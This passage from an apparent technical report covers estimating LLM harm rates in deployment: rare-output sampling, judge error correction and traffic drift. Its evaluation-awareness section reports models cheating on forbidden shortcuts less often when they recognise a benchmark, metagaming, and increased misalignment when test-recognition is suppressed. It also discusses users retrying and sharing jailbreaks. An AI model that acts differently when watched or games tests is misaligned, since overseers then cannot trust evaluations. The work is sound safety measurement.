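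The resulting estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies. However, Angell and colleagues made this comparison only for prompts with at least one harmful reply among the 10,000. By the rule of three, a prompt with none could still have a harm probability of up to 0.03%. The method also produces estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary replies could confirm.

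Even without the modified model, repeated sampling can distinguish models that look alike after one reply. When limited to their most probable reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply was 74% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* (2026), blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusals have been disabled, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the proportion of the original model, as long as the rate was below 50%. They fit a line to the blends that comply often enough to measure, then extend it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

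The test was to identify, among requests the model had refused 100 times, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. But the score measures only how well a method ranks requests. Estimates that were all a hundred times too high would score just as well, so the result doesn't show that the method's estimated rates are accurate.

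A reader commented on the post that the modified model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original insults users with one word once in a million replies and with another once in 100,000, and the modified model uses only the rarer word more often. The extrapolation would then give a rate of one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate. Importance sampling is correct on average, but it has the same weakness in practice, because nearly every sample will miss the more common word if the modified model almost never uses it.

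These methods need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues also tested only single messages and models that don't reason before they answer.

### How wording changes the harm probability

Weighting replies gives an accurate h(x) for the prompts in the test, but it doesn't correct for differences between those prompts and the ones users write. Users will phrase their requests differently, and the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested could change h(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one demeaning request, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 0.15% in the worst of 25 paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from practically zero to 14%.

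Angell and colleagues respond by measuring many prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They put 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases in an evaluation set, which predicted the worst harm probabilities in the other 70% well. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so if they assigned paraphrases to the two sets one by one, as their description suggests, nearly every prompt in the 70% was a rewording of a request in the evaluation set. Real users also make requests that the test didn't include.

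Output-side methods would be more useful for forecasting if the analyst applied them to prompts drawn from traffic. With n traffic prompts and k ordinary replies to each, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

Var_P(h)/n + E_P[h(1 − h)]/(nk).

Better measurement of h(x) reduces only the second term. For models A and B and a sample of 10,000 traffic prompts, the effect on the standard error is large:

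| Per 100,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Standard error, one reply per prompt | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard error, h(x) known exactly | 3.1 | 1.5 |

B gains more because its harm is spread thinly over ordinary prompts, and every sample contains many of those. A's estimate still depends on how many jailbreak-like prompts the sample contains, and the expected number is one. Even so, if h(x) is known exactly and both models are given the same prompts, an analyst would correctly identify A as safer unless the sample contained five or more jailbreak-like prompts, which has a probability of about 0.4%.

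In practice, h(x) is not known exactly, and a developer with plenty of logs can more simply sample one ordinary reply to each of many new prompts. Each such reply reduces the variance more than another ordinary reply to an old prompt would. Importance sampling is worth using when prompts are scarce, or when the modified model makes each reply much more informative. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, partly because typical safe prompts have harm probabilities too small to check by ordinary sampling. They describe estimating frequencies on realistic user prompts as a valuable next step.

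### Rare outputs under a specified input distribution

Wu and Hilton average over prompts instead of studying each one separately. They define the input distribution with an explicit formula and estimate the probability that an input drawn from it makes the model produce a particular output.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions of short texts, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, with each token drawn independently. The paper found the true probabilities of output tokens by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the chosen token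 even once.

They compared two approaches. One of these, importance sampling, looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often and weights the results to compensate. One version adjusts the frequency of each input token separately, and it worked better on the smaller models. Another version changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter in combination, and it worked better on the larger models.

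Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding any input that produces it. Its more successful version records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

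Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for examples can be hopeless. They mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

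A failure rate of one in a billion on artificial text can matter to a chatbot's users because a shift in the input distribution can make rare failures common, especially when an adversary chooses the inputs or a model behaves well only when it appears to be in training. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, then checking that catastrophic outputs are extremely rare under it.

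The largest importance weight determines how low the measured rate of harm has to be. If that weight is a million, the analyst can guarantee a traffic rate below one in 1,000 only by showing that the measured rate is below one in a billion. A distribution that covers every long conversation would have weights far larger than a million, so the analyst would have to estimate even smaller rates.

The method is far from producing such guarantees. Wu and Hilton point out that real harms usually involve long outputs or actions in the world, while they study single output tokens that a developer could filter out. Real prompts also don't consist of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate the inputs. This would make the texts more realistic, but the analyst would still have to show that the second model's distribution covers what users send.

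### Choosing which conversations to judge

A developer with millions of logged conversations may be unable to judge them all and may want to select those most likely to contain harm. One such method is OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models that output a probability, to identify "high-value data for evaluation". Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers, which a classifier can use to find conversations similar to known failures.

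OpenAI presents LASER as a way to make safety evaluation more efficient, which is a different goal from estimating a rate without bias. An unbiased estimate requires the sampler to give every conversation a known, positive chance of selection, and the analyst to divide each result by that chance. OpenAI's short description of LASER mentions neither step, so a failure rate on data selected this way shouldn't be treated as the failure rate across all traffic unless OpenAI also reports the selection probabilities.

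A small random sample of the remaining conversations can bound the rate instead. Suppose a classifier selects 1,000 conversations from a million, and the judge finds that 300 of them are harmful. The rate for the whole million is at least 30 per 100,000. If the judge also checks 10,000 random conversations from the other 999,000 and finds no harm, then by the rule of three the harmful rate among those 999,000 is below 0.03%, or about 300 further harmful conversations. The overall rate is then between 30 and 60 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, after 11,000 judgements instead of a million.

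## Checking that the tested system behaves like the deployed one

A harm rate describes the system that produced the replies, which may not be the system that users reach. Reweighting and replay both assume that the harm probability h(x) is the same function in the test and in use. But a product adds system instructions, filters, tools and sampling settings to its model, and changing any of these can change the replies. Most of the largest errors in OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from such differences rather than from the prompts.

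### Filters, settings and instructions

Suppose models A and B from the earlier example run behind an output filter. The filter removes 99% of the harmful replies to openly harmful and jailbreak-like prompts, but none of the harmful replies to ordinary and sensitive prompts, because those replies look harmless. On the evaluation, A's harm rate falls from 10.0% to 0.12%, a factor of more than 80. In traffic, A's rate falls only from 6.8 to 2.0 per 100,000, and B's from 12.8 to 10.4. A developer who tests the model without the filter therefore can't estimate the filtered traffic rate by assuming that the filter reduces harm by the same proportion in traffic as on the test.

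Several parts of a system often change together. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested one openly available model in two set-ups. One used the developer's own hosting, with reasoning and the provider's filter on. The other used a different host, with reasoning off and no filter. An audit like this can show how much the set-up matters, but not whether the filter alone caused a gap between the two results.

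System instructions count as part of the prompt, so a test that omits them uses the wrong prompts. An analyst can instead treat fixed instructions as part of the map from prompts to outputs. This gives the same harm rate in deployment, but the analyst has to do it throughout, because otherwise it's easy to leave the instructions out altogether.

### How recognisable tests are

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, using ordinary production conversations, replays of such conversations, and traditional tests. The tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to provoke scheming or reward hacking.

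They took three measurements. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as coming from an evaluation or from real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

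| Measure, GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three measures. Replaying therefore removes most of the cues that a conversation is a test, at least in chat.

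The detector could tell the transcripts apart, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 noticed the difference while it was working. The detector read the whole transcript afterwards and had to answer a direct question. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The detector also identified the capability tests almost perfectly, although the monitor found no reasoning about alignment evaluations in them.

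Part of the production figure comes from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. Since real traffic contains some prompts that look like tests, a developer who made every test prompt look unlike a test would make the test set less test-like than real traffic.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of these three measurements shows how much the harm rate would change if the model believed a test was real use. A monitor judged that awareness and metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays, but that judgment is an interpretation of the model's reasoning. Estimating the effect requires an experiment that changes the cue and keeps the task the same.

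peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment of this kind on two of Anthropic's models. The task tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and one version began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The fivefold drop is nevertheless large, and it suggests that an effect measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

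A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it notices the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, so these tests made the agents look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered that rate.

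Evaluation situations are difficult to match to real ones, so the gap between evaluation and production could partly come from the evaluations being harder. The experiment with stated objectives doesn't have this problem. That experiment may also help explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found a similar distinction in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. They sampled 500 replies to each of the 55 harmful requests that had produced the most evaluation awareness.

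| What the reasoning mentions | Share of replies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of neither in particular | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If awareness caused the whole difference, removing that awareness would lower refusals to 34.7% and raise compliance from about 55% to 65%, a factor of 1.2. But part of the difference may come from the requests themselves, because some both look more like tests and are easier to refuse.

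To check for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took replies whose reasoning didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning, and let the model continue. Compliance was 21.9 percentage points higher when the new sentence was about testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions than when it was about testing its ability to refuse. (One passage of the paper reverses the signs of the individual shifts, apparently by mistake.) Both sentences were about a test, so the 21.9 points don't measure the difference between a test and deployment.

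Other researchers change the model's internal activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steers models towards or away from awareness of being tested, and warns that a model that thinks it is in a test may also comply more readily, because its answers seem to have no real consequences. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Other such representations and random controls had much smaller effects.

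However, steering changes the model rather than the prompt, so the steered model has its own h. Steering may affect refusals directly, and Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive while the model wrote about being tested, and fixed them at their average values from the rest of its reasoning. Statements about tests nearly disappeared and refusals fell, even in replies that wouldn't have mentioned a test. The missing statements accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When they preserved the part of the neurons' output that contributes to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while statements about tests remained rare.

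An evaluator also can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts expressed no awareness of being tested, and the signal in the activations barely predicted which replies did (rank correlation below 0.19).

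In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add more type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when a prompt looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a 7.0% gap in type-hint use between test and deployment remained. In a smaller experiment with another model, the gap was 65.3%. The researchers trained this habit deliberately, so the result shows only that behaviour can depend on a test cue without any visible reasoning about it.

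Developers' reports often leave out how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. But the card gives little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer, so readers can't use the 43% alone to correct a harm rate.

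These effects are small compared with the effect of choosing difficult prompts. The largest here is fivefold, while GPT-5.4's harassment rate was about 330 times as high on Challenging Prompts as in production. If awareness of being tested makes a model more careful, it lowers the test rate, so it can't explain why that rate is so much higher than the production rate. Awareness matters more for a replay, where a fivefold error would be among the worst, and for tests of deliberate misbehaviour, where finding none may be the main evidence of safety.

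### Changed prompts and changed systems

A cue that makes the model more careful is part of the prompt, so it leaves h unchanged. But the test contains only prompts with the cue, which is a failure of overlap. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how sensitive h can be to such wording. A test model produced a particular marker more often when its system instructions called the scenario an evaluation, and almost never when they said it wasn't one. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

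A difference in the serving system that leaves no trace in the prompt does change h. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of certain requests in a test and 5% of the same requests from users. The test prompts may contain a cue that makes the model more careful. Or the evaluator may have used an output filter that removes 80% of harmful replies, which the product lacks. Exchanging the prompts and the systems separates the two explanations:

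| Prompts and system | Harm rate if the cue is responsible | Harm rate if the filter is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts, test system | 1% | 1% |
| Test prompts, deployed system | 1% | 5% |
| User prompts, test system | 5% | 1% |
| User prompts, deployed system | 5% | 5% |

If the cue is responsible, the evaluator needs prompts without it, which can come from rewriting the test or replaying real conversations. Weighting the results by topic won't help, because the test prompts on every topic contain the cue. If 100 of 1,000 test prompts lacked it, the evaluator could estimate the rate, but only from those 100.

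If the filter is responsible, even a perfect sample of user prompts gives the wrong harmful-output rate. The evaluator has to send the prompts through the deployed system or measure the filter's effect separately. A developer can check for hidden differences with the same-model replay that Williams and colleagues used to isolate errors caused by their environment.

### Simulating tools for agents

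With agents, changes to the prompt are harder to separate from changes to the system. When an agent runs a command, the result becomes part of the prompt for its next step, so an unrealistic result is a test cue in that prompt. But if we consider the whole task from the first message, the tools are part of the system, and an unrealistic result means that the tested system differs from the deployed one.

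A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and rebuilding the files, networks and services behind them is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the very harm that the evaluation is meant to forecast, such as leaking data. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the tool results, using about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They gave this simulator four aids:

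- The original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the recorded result, including any temporary failure of a service.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need a network.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

The recorded conversation becomes less useful once the new model acts differently from the old one. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and these tasks may be easier to simulate than the rest.

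The team measured realism by showing a GPT-5.4 discriminator a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening, in random order, and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had improved the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds, so the discriminator wasn't a weak first attempt.

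Passing this test doesn't guarantee an accurate harm rate. Even if no discriminator could be right more than 50.5% of the time, the total variation distance between real and simulated continuations could be as high as 1%. Harm rates could then differ by up to 1,000 per 100,000, far more than most of the rates OpenAI forecasts. Comparing the harm rates directly is more informative. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 with simulated tools, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real internal use.

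### How judge errors distort low rates

The judge is also part of the measured system. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is H, the judge reports

m = sH + f(1 − H).

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (s) and 0.1% of harmless ones (f). On a difficult test where 10% of replies are harmful, it correctly flags 9% of all replies and wrongly flags 0.09%, so the measured rate is 9.1%, close to the true rate. In traffic where 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful, it correctly flags 9 per 100,000 and wrongly flags about 100, so the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate.

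These false alarms also make relative changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate rose from 10 to 40 per 100,000, the measured rate would rise from 109 to 136. A forecast of 10 when the true rate was 40 would therefore look wrong by a factor of 1.25 instead of 4.

Solving the equation for H gives the correction

H = (m − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the estimator is unbiased if s and f are known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both by comparing the judge's labels with trusted human ones.

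The estimate of f must be very accurate when harm is rare. If the analyst assumes 0.1% and the actual value is 0.11%, the corrected rate in the example is 21 per 100,000 instead of 10. If the actual value is 0.09%, the corrected rate is −1 per 100,000. Checking 10,000 harmless replies would turn up about 10 false alarms and leave a standard error in f of about 32 per 100,000. Reducing that error to 1 per 100,000 would take about 10 million human labels.

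According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, as it is for a judge that barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. A good judge avoids that problem but not the one in the example, where s − f is large (0.899) but m − f is tiny.

Corrected rates do sometimes fall below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), this happened to three of four rates on a film data set, because the judge's false-positive rate there was estimated from only three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero. Its judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs of comments, or 3.2%, so any measured rate below that becomes zero. A zero produced this way isn't evidence that the true rate is zero.

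The judge's s and f are averages over a base distribution. A judge may often flag careful answers about explosives as harmful but hardly ever flag a recipe. Its false-positive rate f would then be high on a test full of dangerous requests and low in traffic. Applying the test's f to traffic could push the corrected rate far below zero, so the analyst needs human labels from the same population as the replies being judged.

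A very low measured rate means that f must also be low. False alarms are part of m, so f can't exceed m/(1 − H), which is close to m when harm is rare. OpenAI's judge flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 production turns, so its false-positive rate for self-harm on that traffic was at most about 3.7 per 100,000, apart from sampling error. GPT-5's rate for extremism was only 0.1 per 100,000, but that is too few flags to determine f precisely. The judge in the example raises far more false alarms, 100 per 100,000. The measured rate for fabricated facts was 322.3 per 100,000, so the limit can't rule out that a large share of those flags were false alarms.

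A measured rate can be low because the judge misses most of the harm. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge evaluating customer-service-style transaction agents detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags when the judge may have missed every failure.

When harm is rare, people can recheck every flagged reply instead of estimating f. In 200,000 turns, the judge in the example would flag about 218 replies, 18 of them harmful. Dividing 18 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 20 harmful replies, or 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the sensitivity is known. OpenAI used manual review this way to check for metagaming, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of employees' Codex conversations.

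Sensitivity is harder to check. The judge would miss about 2 harmful replies among the other 199,782, and a random check of 10,000 of these would probably find neither. The analyst can test the judge on replies already known to be harmful, but most of those come from difficult test prompts. If those replies are more blatant than the harmful ones in ordinary conversations, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected harm rate too low.

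## Allowing for traffic that changes after release

A forecast made before a release is based on past traffic, which may differ from the prompts users send afterwards. Some changes would happen with any model, while others happen because people respond to the new one.

### Why traffic changes

Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools, world events and seasons among the causes. A new tool can create prompts that hardly existed before. For example, if a chatbot gains access to users' email, its prompts start to contain other people's messages, and reweighting older conversations can't represent these prompts. A change in privacy settings can alter which logs are available for a replay even if the traffic stays the same.

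The mix of topics can change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reports that in the Australian part of WildChat, writing often made up a third to a half of each month's conversations in 2023 and early 2024. The largest category in June 2025 had 60% of conversations, up from 34% in January. Some of that growth may come from unusual bursts of activity in WildChat's later data.

The overall mix of traffic can change even when individual users' habits don't. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* groups users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, by the quarter of their first conversation. It attributes the overall trends to differences between earlier and later joiners, not to changes in individual users' habits. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that its participants did change, covering more topics over time and moving towards sensitive ones such as health and mental health. Both findings may be right,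 since the products and participants differ. An analyst who follows a fixed panel of users would see changes in their habits but miss changes caused by new users joining.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that the range of topics grew markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that people responded to the new model.

### Traffic that depends on the model

When people respond to the model, the traffic distribution depends on the model. If Pₘ is the distribution of traffic that model m receives, the harm rate in deployment is Hₘ(Pₘ), so replacing the model changes both the harm probabilities and the prompts over which we average them.

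Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this dependence for predictive models. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. They then define two averages:

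performative risk: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

decoupled performative risk: DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the new model's performative risk is its harm rate in deployment, H_new(P_new). A replay estimates the decoupled risk, H_new(P_old).

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always receives the same distribution, which rules out seasons and world events. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add an outside component that changes with time. If Rₜ is that component and αₜ its share, the distribution at time t is

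Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Rₜ.

Only the first term depends on the model. Suppose a tenth of traffic changes in response to a new model, and the harm rate on that tenth rises from 50 to 200 per 100,000. The overall rate then rises by 15 per 100,000 if the rate on the other nine-tenths stays the same.

Both papers study whether repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped in the model's parameters) and the data change only slightly in response to the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach a stable result. Lee and Zrnic find that retraining on recent data works when outside changes are mild, but not when they are unpredictable. A language model's harm rate doesn't satisfy the convexity condition, so these theorems don't guarantee that patching last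 month's attacks will eventually produce a stable rate.

An experiment with image generators shows that people's prompts can change substantially with the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts, and didn't tell them which. People using the ordinary DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2, and their images were 0.0164 closer to the target on a similarity scale.

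The researchers then replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The gain was 0.0084, about half of the total, so a replay before the release would have missed the other half. The experiment measured image quality and paid a bonus for good results, so we can't infer from it how much harm rates depend on people adapting their prompts. But it shows that people can adapt within a single session of about 20 minutes.

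### Retrying and sharing prompts that work

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts in a week. Among them, 1,000 users each send one jailbreak-like prompt. For 900 of these prompts h is 0.01, and for the other 100 it is 0.5. The remaining 999,000 prompts are ordinary, with h = 0.00001. The expected number of harmful replies is

900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.5 + 999,000 × 0.00001 = 69,

or 6.9 per 100,000 prompts.

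Now suppose each of the 1,000 users repeats the same prompt in a new chat until it gets a harmful reply, up to ten times. The average number of attempts is [1 − (1 − h)¹⁰]/h, which is 9.6 for the weak prompts and 2.0 for the strong ones. The users send about 8,800 jailbreak-like prompts in total and receive 186 harmful replies to them.

Alternatively, suppose each user tries once, and those who succeed post their prompts online. We expect 59 successes, 50 of them from strong prompts. If all 1,000 users copy one of the 59 posted prompts at random the next week, the average harm probability of their prompts is (50 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.01)/59, or 0.425.

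| Users' behaviour | Jailbreak-like share of traffic | Average h of those prompts | Harm rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 0.10% | 5.9% | 6.9 |
| Up to ten attempts each | 0.87% | 2.1% | 19.4 |
| Copying prompts that worked | 0.10% | 42.5% | 43.5 |

The function h is the same in every row. Retrying raises the rate by making jailbreak-like prompts more common, while copying raises it by replacing weak prompts with strong ones. Copying selects prompts the same way that building a test from past failures does.

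A replay predicts this effect poorly because the jailbreaks circulating before a release are the ones that worked on the old model. If the new model resists them, the replay gives a low rate, but the actual rate may climb once users find and share prompts that work on the new model.

### Variation within one deployment

Rates can also change considerably while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared the weekly variation in misbehaviour rates within a deployment with the change from one model to the next. They excluded weeks with few conversations, and they excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment. Across categories, the median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was greater, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

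Some of the variation within a deployment comes from sources other than users' requests. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate those effects from changes in traffic. Chance probably contributed too. GPT-5's sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if evenly spread. If the weekly figures come from this sample, a harm with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce only one or two flagged replies in a typical week, and its measured weekly rate would fluctuate even if neither the users nor the model changed.

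Taken at face value, the weekly comparison supports replaying only the most recent conversations. A developer as large as OpenAI gives up little precision by using only recent data, because it can draw 200,000 turns from a single week.

For a small product, it is harder to choose between the latest week of data and a longer average. With 15,000 turns a week and a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, one week contains about 3 harmful replies and ten weeks contain about 30. With one week of data, the standard error is 58% of the rate, and with ten weeks it is 18%. The latest week therefore gives a better estimate of the current rate only if that rate differs from the ten-week average by more than about half.

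Recent traffic also can't show what changes the release itself will cause, because it comes from users of the old model. Williams and colleagues caution that their results for the GPT-5 series don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### The LENS study of shifting prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests how models trained on some users' prompts perform on other users' prompts. Its framework, LENS, sorts opening messages from WildChat by date, location and user group, with groups based on when people started using the chatbot and how often they used it.

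LENS makes 192 comparisons, each between two versions of the same base model. One version trains on prompts from a different group than the test prompts, such as users in another city or prompts from earlier months. The other, called the oracle, trains on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. GPT-4o judges which version gives better answers to 100 test prompts. The study used three open base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts.

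The table gives averages over the three base models. MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two collections of text, averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts became less similar as the time between training and test data grew, and models trained on older prompts tended to lose more often. A manual check of 30 pairs of prompts suggested that later ones were longer and had more detailed instructions.

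The average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality. In the time comparisons, a 44% loss rate against a 37% win rate is a fairly small disadvantage. The similarity scores don't explain the losses on their own, since user groups were more alike than time periods but produced twice as many losses. One possible reason is that the oracle's training period in the time comparisons included the other model's, so the two had learned from similar data.

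These results may not carry over to harm. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and a fluent answer can be more dangerous than a clumsy one. The comparison also tests different models on the same prompts, whereas traffic drift changes the prompts that a single model receives. LENS provides good evidence that prompts differ across time, groups and places, but it doesn't measure how those differences affect a harm rate.

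### Splitting a changed rate into traffic and model

When a harm rate changes after a release, the analyst needs to know how much of the change came from the prompts. Demographers have the same problem when two populations have different death rates and different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe the method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which divides the difference between a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. For a harm rate, a simple version has four steps:

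1. Sort random samples of traffic from before and after the release into the same strata, and apply the same judge to both.
2. Estimate each stratum's share and harm probability before (pᵢ and hᵢ) and after (pᵢ′ and hᵢ′).
3. Compute Σ pᵢ′hᵢ, the rate the old model would have had on the new traffic.
4. Subtract the old rate from this figure to get the traffic part, and subtract this figure from the new rate to get the model part.

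As a formula,

Σ pᵢ′hᵢ′ − Σ pᵢhᵢ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)hᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(hᵢ′ − hᵢ).

Suppose sensitive prompts grow from 1% to 3% of traffic while their harm probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. All other prompts are ordinary, and their harm probability stays at 0.00001.

| Harmful replies per 100,000 prompts | Sensitive | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old traffic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
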